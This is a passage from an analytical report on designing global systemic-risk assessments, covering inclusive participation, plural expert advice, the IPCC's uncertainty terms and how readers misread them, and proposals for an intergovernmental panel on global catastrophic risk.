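This would be a better conversation than one limited to a score for "extreme heat", though the officials can't use STEER to estimate how likely a blackout is. The quality of the answers also depends on who takes part, and using STEER doesn't guarantee that anyone from the building sites or the rented flats will. ASRA promotes it as a shared workspace for departments such as finance, health and energy. Bringing departments together is useful, but the principles call for much broader inclusion. ASRA may come closer to that in its pilots on food systems in Africa and Latin America, supported by a $150,000 grant from the McKnight Foundation, an American family foundation whose partners there are mostly small farmers.

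ASRA says more than 250 early adopters had signed up by October, which is evidence of demand but not of results. The launch announcement quotes two people who had tried the tool, one of whom, Jácome-Polit, had helped write the principles.

### From principles to rules

To make a global review inclusive, its organisers would have to turn these principles into rules. They would first have to decide who sets the scope, because people who join after the list of risks is fixed can do little more than comment on it. The organisers could publish a draft list, invite additions for two months, and then publish every suggestion they rejected, with the reason for rejecting it.

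They should also plan for inclusion at every later step. IISD's *An Intersectional Approach to Climate Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a workshop that did this for each step of a climate assessment. An intersectional approach looks at how disadvantages such as poverty and disability combine. The participants tested their ideas on fictional communities, which keeps a discussion concrete, but real communities would also need to see the draft so they could point out where it misunderstands them.

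Selecting participants is harder, because no single method works for every purpose. A lottery is fair in that organisers can't pick their friends. But if they drew 100 people in proportion to world population, more than half would come from South, East and South-East Asia and quite possibly none from a Pacific island, even though rising seas threaten some islands' existence. A sensible panel might fill most seats by lottery and reserve the rest for unusually exposed groups, which would choose their own representatives.

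Participants must also be able to afford to come. A fisherman who attends for a day loses a day's catch, while a professor still draws her university salary. Richardson and colleagues tell organisers to secure the necessary resources but don't mention paying participants. At $150 a day, paying 100 people for six days would cost $90,000 before travel and interpreters. To protect participants' independence, the review should pay everyone the same published rate, whatever they say.

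Representing local and Indigenous people in a review is a separate problem from using their knowledge as evidence. Richardson and colleagues list Indigenous peoples with women, young people and the Global South as voices that assessments have marginalised. But an Indigenous hunter may also have forty years of observations about when the sea ice forms, and assessors should treat those as evidence, not just as a point of view. They could record who observed what, where and for how long, then compare the observations with satellite data and investigate any disagreement. The hunter's community should decide which observations the review may publish, and should be credited as an author where the argument depends mainly on its knowledge.

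Local knowledge, like an economist's expertise, is reliable only on some subjects. The hunter probably knows more than any satellite analyst about which routes across the ice are safe in March, but he has no special insight into the global economy.

### Several conclusions instead of one

Even a well-chosen group will disagree, and the usual practice is to negotiate until everyone can sign one text. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argued against this in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*. He thought that governments press experts for a single, definite answer even when knowledge is too incomplete to support one. In his example, individual studies of the harm that different power sources do to health and the environment often give quite precise results, but the results vary so widely between studies that there is no clear consensus.

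Stirling distinguished several ways knowledge can be incomplete. Experts may know what could happen but not how likely it is. They may disagree about which outcomes matter, or how to describe them. Or they may not know what could happen at all. Committees tend to treat all of these as risks with known probabilities.

He recommended what he called plural and conditional advice, in which advisers report several conclusions and say which assumptions or values lead to each.

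The city with the heatwave shows why this could matter. Suppose it can afford either air conditioners for poor households or cooling centres with generators. In a severe heatwave the air conditioners would save 100 lives if the grid held but only 20 if it failed. The centres would save 60 either way. If the chance of a blackout is *p*, the air conditioners save on average

100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 100 − 80*p*

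lives, which is more than 60 only if *p* is below 50 per cent. Now suppose the electricity company puts the chance at 20 per cent and independent engineers put it at 70. A committee that split the difference would say 45 per cent, calculate that the air conditioners save 64 lives, and recommend them. The mayor would never learn that the advice depended on an average that neither side believed.

Under Stirling's approach, the committee would tell the mayor that the air conditioners are better if the company is right (84 lives against 60) and the cooling centres are better if the engineers are right (60 against 44). It would add that a mayor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome should choose the centres whoever is right, because the air conditioners might save only 20 lives. The mayor still has to decide, but she now knows what the decision depends on and might pay for an inspection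 of the grid first.

A global review could publish each minority view with the assumption it rests on, the evidence behind it, the number of panel members who share it and what would change their minds. Panel members should be able to sign a dissent, or withhold their names if their governments might punish them.

### What critics could say

ASRA's principles commit assessors to contested values before they examine any evidence. A government that sees forests mainly as timber would reject the sanctity of non-human life. The transformation principle also comes close to prescribing the remedy in advance, though the best remedy for the city might be a few new electrical transformers.

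Richardson and colleagues would rightly reply that no assessment is neutral, because calling something a risk involves a judgement about what matters. Somebody who measures floods by the value of buildings has also made a moral choice, probably without noticing. But that doesn't mean a review has to adopt ASRA's values in particular. It could report deaths, financial damage and lost species separately and let readers weigh them.

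The main disagreement is probably over whether the principles can be adopted separately. Governments with very different politics could agree to consult the people at risk, publish assumptions and admit uncertainty, but far fewer would accept sanctity and transformation. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge a tension between principles about procedure and principles about outcomes, but they insist that theirs are an integrated set and "not a menu". A review that needs the consent of many governments would almost certainly have to adopt some of the principles without the others.

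Wide participation is also slow and expensive, although the pilots suggest that it is affordable. At about $31,000 each, one pilot-sized study for each of the 28 risks on the UN's list would cost roughly $875,000, and studies in five places for each risk would cost about $4.4 million. The cost would be higher if the pilot teams relied on unpaid time or other grants. A six-month study fits easily into a review published every year or two, but would be too slow once a crisis had started.

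Participants may also not be representative. People who come to workshops tend to be confident and well connected, and a 22-year-old invited to speak for "youth" has no mandate. How much this matters depends on what the participants are there to do. One nurse who knows that the clinic has no backup generator is enough to supply that missing fact, however untypical she is. But who takes part matters a great deal when the group is deciding how much a city should spend to protect its poorest tenants, and choosing participants by lottery is then much safer than inviting them by name.

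Plural findings may be the hardest part to defend to a busy minister, who could reasonably complain that she asked for advice and got three answers. Worse, she could pick whichever conclusion suited her and claim that the experts supported it. Advisers can limit the first problem by reporting only disagreements that would change the decision. They can't prevent the second, but they can make it riskier for her by stating the condition each conclusion depends on. A mayor who chose the air conditioners, for example, would have publicly accepted the company's estimate that the grid would probably hold, and after a few hot summers people would have a better idea of whether that estimate was right.

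## How the IPCC states uncertainty, and what a global review could adopt

People who use a risk assessment need to know how certain each conclusion is, in terms that keep the same meaning throughout. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988 to assess climate research, has been refining a set of terms for this since 2000. A global review could adopt most of them, but many readers misunderstand the terms, and the lowest likelihood category is too broad for the rarest catastrophes.

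### Confidence and likelihood

In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell authors to judge confidence in a finding, meaning how well founded it is, separately from its likelihood. To judge confidence, authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and grade agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two grades into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for combining them, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same evidence.

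Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so "likely" could mean 67 per cent or 99 per cent. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer report authors to give a narrower numerical range whenever they know enough to do so.

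Confidence and likelihood need separate scales. Everyone can be very confident that a coin is about as likely as not to land heads, but someone who says there is a "fifty-fifty" chance that a new technology will cause a war may simply have no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so, without giving a level of confidence or a probability. They should normally state the probability of an event only if their confidence is high or very high.

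The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on one opinion, become too sure of it, and rely too heavily on figures from earlier reports. One remedy is for each author to write down a private estimate before the discussion. The chapter should then include a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding, so that an outsider can see where the label came from.

### How one finding got its label

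The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse would cool much of northern Europe. In 2013 the IPCC judged with high confidence that an abrupt collapse this century was "very unlikely" under the emissions scenarios it considered. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) later used the IPCC's sentence to test how experts read the terms.

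A collapse by 2100 either happens or doesn't, so the IPCC could give it a probability if the evidence was good enough. None of the many climate models run under the same scenarios showed an abrupt collapse before 2100. Such consistent results count as strong evidence and high agreement, which supports high confidence and allows a likelihood term.

The choice of "very unlikely" was an expert judgement about how far to trust the models, and could not have been calculated. Every model agreed, but models can share the same mistakes, and most of these left out meltwater from Greenland, which would weaken the circulation. Their agreement was therefore not enough to justify "exceptionally unlikely", which means a chance below 1 per cent.

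For the period after 2100, the same report expressed low confidence, because there were few studies and their results were equivocal, and it did not rule out a collapse. In 2021 the IPCC expressed only medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. Eight more years of research had made the IPCC less sure, and its vocabulary for stating confidence allowed it to report the change.

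### What readers think the words mean

The IPCC rated its best-known finding, that humans are causing global warming, "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) points out that these labels stood for probabilities of more than 66, 90 and 95 per cent, but that the summary for policymakers gave the figures only in a footnote.

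Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. One group got no help, while another could open the IPCC's conversion table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

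| Term | IPCC range | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, figures beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no figures, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. The conversion table, which was a click away, helped only slightly. Budescu and colleagues report that printing figures beside the words cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 per cent, but their results for the two groups separately imply a smaller fall, to about 46 per cent. Half the readers who saw the figures still put some of the terms in the wrong order.

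A much larger study found the same pattern outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27 per cent of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40 per cent when they saw the figures. That is a worthwhile gain from a simple change, but most people still interpreted the terms differently from the IPCC even when shown the official range.

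Budescu thinks the ranges are partly to blame, because "very likely" covers a wider span in everyday speech than 90 to 100 per cent. Definitions drawn from how Americans use the words matched about 40 per cent of British and Australian readings, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's definitions. He recommends new ranges that don't overlap. Switching would make the IPCC's new reports harder to compare with its old ones, because "very likely" would no longer mean the same thing. A new global review has no earlier reports to stay consistent with, so it could start with better definitions.

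IPCC authors interviewed by Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net disagreed about how the panel should respond to the larger study. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". But people who misunderstand a word usually don't realise they have, so they would have had no reason to object.

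The experts who write the reports don't all use the language the same way either. When Kause and colleagues surveyed contributors in 2018, 81 per cent of physical scientists said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very often, compared with 53 per cent of social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the exact gap is unreliable. But a global review would need many more political scientists, economists and historians than the IPCC does, and it would have to train them. Kause and colleagues also found that experts' confidence depended more on the strength of the evidence than on agreement. I think reviewers should do the same, since a panel can agree for bad reasons.

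### Does consensus hide the extremes?

Clearer wording doesn't help if the estimates behind it understate the risk. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the IPCC's pursuit of consensus was leading to such estimates. That year's IPCC report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s but left out possible rapid changes in ice flow, because the published research gave no good basis for estimating them. A coastal planner who treated 59 centimetres as the upper limit would have underestimated the possible rise.

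This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose ten members of a panel think the sea could rise by at most 1 metre, and two think it could rise by 2 metres. All twelve can sign a statement that a rise of up to 1 metre is likely, and the report then leaves out the possibility of 2 metres.

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues suggested in 2013 that scientists' professional values push the same way, because researchers prize restraint and so tend to err "on the side of least drama". Herrando-Pérez (2019) argued that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty makes its reporting conservative. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues complained that researchers, including the IPCC, had studied warming of 3°C or more too little given how likely it was, and called for a special report on catastrophic climate change. Their complaint is mainly about attention, so someone could accept it and still think the IPCC's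 stated probabilities were right.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that people can also overstate catastrophic risks, and that much climate research already relies on implausibly high emissions. The IPCC has also partly answered the earlier criticism. The 2010 guidance encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects, and its private estimates should make it harder for a majority to suppress a minority's concerns. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It also said that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, which gave planners the larger figure even though the IPCC had low confidence in it.

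The two sides could settle part of the dispute by checking old projections against what happened. If forecasters give 90 per cent ranges that are equally likely to miss high or low, about one outcome in twenty should land above the range. If one in five does, the forecasters are underestimating the chance of high outcomes. There are enough measurements of sea level and temperature for this test, but not of global catastrophes.

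A global review would also need more categories at the bottom of the scale. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers all probabilities from zero to 1 per cent. For an event that would kill a billion people, a 1 per cent chance means 10 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 1,000. The review should give the probabilities of such events in figures, perhaps as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", and say when experts can't narrow the range further.

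### When there are few past cases

Assessors of war or new technology have much less to work from than climate scientists, who have long records and physical laws. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of use had been 3.6 per cent every year, the probability of no use in those 81 years would have been only about 5 per cent, so the record is evidence against an annual chance much higher than that. But it hardly helps to distinguish between 1 per cent a year and 0.1 per cent. Weapons, leaders and alliances have also changed so much that assuming a constant chance is unjustified.

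People, unlike storms, can also react to the assessment. A government that reads that its neighbour will probably attack may mobilise and so make war more likely, or it may negotiate. Assessors should therefore say which policies their estimate assumes.

When there is so little evidence, a review can express what it knows in several ways, of which a range is the simplest. A chance of nuclear use between 0.1 and 3.6 per cent a year becomes about 1 to 31 per cent over ten years. Even a range this wide may settle some decisions. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $200 billion, it pays for itself on average when the chance of that loss is above half a per cent. The whole ten-year range is above that level, so a government that accepted the range could act without waiting for a better estimate.

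A full distribution shows how likely the experts think each part of the range is. It is useful when they can explain its shape, but a smooth curve can make guesses look like measurements. Assessors can also write scenarios without probabilities, for example one in which a commander mistakes a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Officials can use such a scenario to test whether their hotline works, though readers tend to treat a vivid story as a likely one.

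Sometimes "not known" is the right answer. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) distinguish ignorance from ordinary gaps in knowledge. They use the term for cases where nobody can meaningfully give even a plausible range, perhaps because the mechanism that would cause the harm is unknown. Any number a review forced its experts to give in such a case would be made up. But a review could also use "not known" to avoid an awkward subject, so it should say what is unknown, why, and whether research could change that.

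### Why averages mislead

Suppose half the members of a panel rate the severity of a risk as 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other half rate it as 6. The mean is 4, and so is the median by the usual convention, just as if everybody had answered 4. A government that followed the average would buy moderate protection, which nobody on the panel thinks is right. It would do better to find out why the members disagree, but it can do that only if the review publishes the spread of answers.

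A single rating can also hide an expert's own uncertainty. An expert who rates a risk 3 out of 5 may be sure that the harm would be moderate, or may think trivial and catastrophic harm equally likely.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this second problem by asking experts to spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for a Delphi study covering 24 risks from artificial intelligence over five years. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They could revise their ratings over three rounds in late 2025.

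These were the five risks with the highest mean severity if governments and companies took no further measures against them.

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

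Dangerous capabilities and false information had almost the same mean severity, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of ending in catastrophe. A survey with only one score per risk would not have shown that difference.

The probabilities in the table are also averages, so they can hide the same kind of split. Saeri and colleagues' interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities shows how precisely they know the panel's mean, but individual experts may be much further apart. The experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The researchers have published their data, so others can examine the disagreement.

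The levels themselves warrant some caution. One very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, which is hardly comparable to a million deaths. The panel also consisted of AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

Readers also can't add these estimates up to get an overall chance of catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If each of the 18 had exactly that chance and all were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they had the same individual chances but all happened together or not at all, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance and warn against inferring it. A review of systemic risk would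 have to include that question because it studies the links between risks.

### A model entry

An entry in a global review could combine the IPCC's vocabulary with published disagreement. The example below, a severe solar storm that damages power grids, follows Mastrandrea and colleagues' advice to judge a cause and its effect separately. The separation is useful here because physicists may know fairly well how often such storms occur while engineers disagree about how a storm would affect large transformers.

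**Every number and finding in this entry is invented.**

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | By 31 December 2036, a solar storm cuts off electricity to at least 100 million people for seven days or more. Grid operators' records will settle whether it happened. |
| Estimate | 2.4 per cent. This is an 8 per cent chance of a severe enough storm, multiplied by a 30 per cent chance that it would cause a blackout on this scale. |
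| Range | 0.2 to 10.5 per cent. The low figure combines a 2 per cent chance of the storm with a 10 per cent chance of the blackout. The high figure combines 15 and 70 per cent. |
| Evidence | On storms: medium evidence and high agreement, from ice cores and 170 years of observations. On blackouts: limited evidence and low agreement, from two smaller storms and computer models. |
| Disagreement | Eight of the 12 engineers put the chance of the blackout at 10 per cent, because they expect operators to shut down equipment in time. Four put it at 70 per cent, because they expect transformers to fail first. With the same chance of a storm, the first view gives 0.8 per cent overall and the second 5.6. |
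| Not known | How long repairs would take if several countries needed new transformers at once. The panel gives no estimate. |
| What would change it | Tests on 40 large transformers, due in 2028. If nearly all survive, the estimate will fall to about 0.8 per cent. If most fail, it will rise to about 5.6. |

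## Proposals for an intergovernmental panel on global risk

An entry like this needs authors governments will trust, and reformers disagree about how to find them. One proposal is a permanent panel modelled on the IPCC. Another is a regular international assessment of climate risk alone. ASRA wants the UN to appoint an official to coordinate work on systemic risk. The hardest choice for a panel is how much control governments should have over its text. Governments may ignore a text they have too little control over, but too much control lets them delay it or cut the parts they dislike.

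### A panel on global catastrophes

Bressler and Alstott (2023), in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, proposed a body that would report only on risks that could cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilisation. This threshold is much higher than Bostrom and Ćirković's "serious damage to human well-being". Neither the Second World War, which killed about 3 per cent of the world's people, nor the Black Death, which killed about 13 per cent, would have met it. The panel would consider poverty and inequality only where they made such a catastrophe more likely.

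The UN General Assembly would create the panel by resolution. Each participating country would appoint one delegate to an assembly, which would elect the panel's leaders and vote on the topics for its reports. Volunteer experts would review published research and do none of their own. One working group would cover particular dangers, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. A second would cover subjects common to them, such as forecasting and how failures spread.

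Unlike the IPCC, the new panel would recommend policies and wouldn't have to reach a consensus. IPCC summaries have to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Bressler and Alstott want the panel to report where experts agree, where they disagree and what they don't know, which is close to the plural advice that Stirling recommended.

The voting rules would work against that aim. Delegates would vote on every line of each summary for policymakers, and keep only lines with at least 90 per cent support. If all 193 UN members voted, 20 governments could strike out a minority view or an awkward recommendation. One of the proposal's two authors later said that the panel might well be more cautious than a single country's assessment, as he thinks the IPCC is. He thought its reports would still show which policies were acceptable worldwide. Diplomats would find that useful, but it would tell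 readers little about unlikely disasters.

A commenter on an online version of the proposal objected that, now that populists are hostile to international experts, a panel like the IPCC could make preparing for other catastrophes as divisive as climate policy has become. The IPCC developed when governments were keen to cooperate, and in the commenter's view it still did little to change the course of climate policy. The commenter preferred efforts led by individual countries.

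The author replied that the IPCC had been a target of polarisation, not a cause, and that it had made the basic facts hard to dispute. He also pointed to IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity founded in 2012, which hasn't divided people. The commenter answered that hardly anyone in American politics cares enough about biodiversity to fight over it. That seems right, so IPBES is weak evidence that a panel on pandemics or artificial intelligence would avoid the polarisation that the IPCC has met. But national and international work needn't compete, since many of the scientists who prepare America's national climate assessment also work on the IPCC's.

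### The call in *Nature*

In *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks*, Stott, Lo and colleagues (2026) made a narrower request, for an internationally mandated assessment of the risks from climate change. The nine authors, who include the director of the British Met Office's climate research centre, say that no such assessment has ever existed, because the IPCC concentrates on what researchers know with the greatest confidence.

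Whether that is true depends on what counts as a risk assessment. The IPCC's mandate already covers the risks of climate change, and one of its working groups studies impacts. But Stott and colleagues mean a method in which the assessor starts with an outcome that people would badly want to avoid, then asks how likely it is and how that likelihood changes with time and policy. A forecaster instead starts with what will probably happen and works out how it would affect people.

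The example given is the Brazilian city of Belém, where the outcome to avoid is more than a week a year of heat and humidity beyond what the human body can tolerate. The chance of this stays near zero all century if emissions are low, but climbs steeply from about 2050 if they are high. A mayor could use this information more easily than a projection of global average temperature.

The results depend heavily on assumptions. Stott and colleagues set the limit of tolerance at a "wet-bulb" temperature (a measure combining heat and humidity) of 29°C, roughly the midpoint of a published range from 26 to 31°C. In their worst case, more than three in four South Americans would face such conditions in 2100, compared with fewer than one in 300 today, but this figure comes from a climate model that projects faster warming than most. They acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate precise probabilities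 reliably.

Stott and colleagues suggest two ways to set up a climate risk assessment. The UN Secretary-General could appoint a climate risk advisory council, funded by the governments that support the idea, or an existing organisation, such as the World Meteorological Organization, could take the lead. The council would probably be quicker, since governments that disliked the idea could stay out. They want a first edition soon, covering only the worst impacts, and then updates perhaps every five years. They say the assessment should report to the highest levels of government, because only leaders at that level can weigh climate change against all their other spending.

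### An officer at the UN

According to PreventionWeb's *World needs a radical new approach to respond to global risks*, ASRA's network of more than 50 experts called in 2024 for a Global Systemic Risk Officer at the UN, with counterparts in national and local governments. The officer would coordinate governments and other organisations, and make sure that global agreements, such as whatever replaces the UN's development goals after 2030, take systemic risk into account.

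An officer could do some things that a panel can't, such as convening the agencies responsible for food, fuel and fertiliser when the prices of all three rise together. In the first UN risk report, Guterres made three commitments without naming an official responsible for them, and this officer would be an obvious person to answer for them.

But one officer couldn't judge how likely an ice sheet or a banking system is to collapse, and would have no authority over national ministries. The officer would have to rely on someone else's assessment, so the UN could sensibly have both an officer and a panel.

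### How the IPCC writes a report

A new panel would probably copy much of its procedure from the IPCC. These are the main stages under the rules that the IPCC (2011) adopted after an outside review.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Invited experts, some of them from governments, draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead and agree on the scope, schedule and budget. |
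| Choosing authors | Governments and other organisations nominate experts. The elected leaders of each working group choose among them, and can add others. They aim for a mix of views, regions, experience and gender. |
| First review | Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. |
| Second review | Governments and experts comment on a revised draft for at least eight weeks. |
| Final comments | Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. |
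| Approval | Government delegates discuss the summary and agree on it line by line. |
| Acceptance | Governments accept the full report as balanced and comprehensive, without going through every line. |

Each chapter of an IPCC report normally has two to four review editors, who check how the authors deal with comments and don't write any of the chapter themselves. Authors must describe opposing views that have significant scientific support. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected. The World Economic Forum and the UN publish nothing comparable for their risk reports.

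A full set of reports takes five to seven years. That is tolerable for sea-level rise, but a chapter on a fast-changing technology could be out of date before governments approve its summary.

### What approval buys and what it costs

Governments can't easily disown a summary that their delegates have approved, because they would have to explain why those delegates agreed to it. Approved findings therefore have a standing that no perception survey has. cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* describes them as a factual basis that all governments recognise. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) credits IPCC findings with contributing to the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and notes that international courts have cited them in rulings.

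The drawback is that governments can remove what they don't like. In April 2014, delegates in Berlin went through a summary on ways to limit climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that they had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. Delegates would agree only to text that made no government uncomfortable. The chapter itself remained in the report, but few ministers read the chapters.

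Arguments over wording can begin years before there is a summary to approve. In February 2025, delegates met in Hangzhou to settle the outlines of the next IPCC reports. Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, wrote afterwards that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms in working documents, including "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" (Portfolio, *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek*, 2025). By removing a term at that stage, governments can discourage authors from covering a subject at all, which leaves no deleted finding for later readers to see.

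Governments can also delay a whole report. In October 2026, IPCC members met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth session in a row to agree when to publish the three main volumes of their next assessment. Many European and small-island states wanted them published before November 2028, when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia were among those that wanted two of the volumes published in 2029. Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), a commentary by someone who has worked on IPCC reports for over thirty years, says that delegates also left without approving a budget for 2027. They were due to try again online in December. The IPCC can now carry on working, according to cash.ch, but its members still haven't agreed on the publication dates.

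The governments asking for more time have a serious argument. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, said that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive". Some researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish their work in time or to take leave for unpaid IPCC work.

But the least developed countries group, whose scientists ought to gain most from a slower timetable, complained about the delay. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions Ahead of Next Global* (2026) reports that Zambia thought the IPCC could meet the 2028 deadline if it gave developing countries more support and avoided overlapping reviews. Several of the countries that want to wait are also large producers of oil, gas or coal, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of their concern is about inclusion.

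### The 2010 review of the IPCC

The IPCC has corrected some of its other weaknesses, but only after an embarrassing mistake in its 2007 report, which said the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) describes the scrutiny that followed. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had created to advise international bodies, to examine how the IPCC worked.

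Twelve experts, chaired by the Princeton economist Harold Shapiro, examined the IPCC's procedures, but not its science, under a contract worth $950,000. They met three times, interviewed people and invited public comments through an online questionnaire, then published their findings at the end of August. A Dutch government agency had already checked part of the 2007 assessment and found that the errors didn't affect its main conclusions.

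The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) recommended that the IPCC strengthen its management, plan how to respond quickly to crises, and describe uncertainty more consistently. It also recommended that the IPCC publish its criteria for choosing participants and for deciding which kinds of evidence to assess. It urged review editors to use their authority to make sure that authors properly considered reviewers' comments and reported genuine controversies.

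The IPCC accepted most of the recommendations that October and finished carrying them out in June 2012. Its statement on the reforms (IPCC, 2012) lists a new executive committee to manage its work between sessions, a one-term limit for its chair and other senior leaders, a conflict-of-interest policy, and new procedures for using research that hasn't been peer reviewed. The IPCC also adopted a formal procedure for handling errors in published reports.

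These changes mostly protect readers from authors' mistakes and bias. They do much less to prevent obstruction by governments, which kept the power to approve text line by line. A new panel should adopt the reforms from the start and commission an outside review in every cycle, instead of waiting for a public embarrassment. Judging by the InterAcademy Council's contract, these reviews would be cheap.

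### Would nuclear-armed states approve the findings?

A panel might get governments to approve an estimate of how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere and how far harvests would fall. It would be much harder to get them to approve a finding that one country's missile deployments had made an accidental war more likely, because that country would have a strong reason to strike it out.

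The IPCC works by consensus, so a single determined government can block such a sentence. Under the 90 per cent rule in Bressler and Alstott's proposal, blocking it would take 20 votes if every country voted. The nine nuclear-armed states couldn't do this by themselves, but they have allies, and NATO has 32 members.

Turnout would matter too. Under the proposal, delegates' votes on topics count only if cast within the one-month deadline. If the same rule applied to votes on the text, the nine could block a line whenever fewer than 90 countries voted.

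A 90 per cent rule might well have ended the IPCC's dispute over dates, because news reports name about ten countries that wanted more time, or roughly 5 per cent of the membership. But those countries include China, India and Russia. If other members outvoted them on a finding, they could truthfully say that they had never agreed to it, and the report would lose much of the value of approval.

Governments could instead help choose the scientists and then leave the text to them. The UN General Assembly did this in August 2025 when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommends the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and report every year, and governments do not vote on the text line by line. This design is faster than the IPCC's and gives governments less control, but it also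 makes the findings easier for them to ignore.

The Assembly took a similar approach to nuclear war in 2024, when it set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. So nuclear-armed states probably can't prevent an independent study, but some of them are unlikely to endorse its results. A global risk panel could ask governments to approve its findings, and publish any they won't approve under the scientists' own names.

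### Is there enough research to review?

The IPCC can draw on tens of thousands of peer-reviewed studies. There is far less research on the collapse of civilisation, partly because it has never happened worldwide. The proposal identifies only one past event that might have been large enough to qualify, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. Some studies suggest that only a few thousand people survived, but the evidence is very uncertain. Governments also keep much of the best information on nuclear and biological weapons secret, so reviewers of published research would never see it.

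The gaps are probably largest where catastrophes interact, one of the subjects Bressler and Alstott most want the panel to examine. A panel could still help by showing what nobody has studied. After IPBES identified gaps in research on biodiversity, for instance, the European Union designed funding to fill them. But the first reports on interacting catastrophes would have to rely heavily on expert judgement, so the panel should mark clearly which statements come from studies and which are its own estimates.

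### Would it duplicate existing work?

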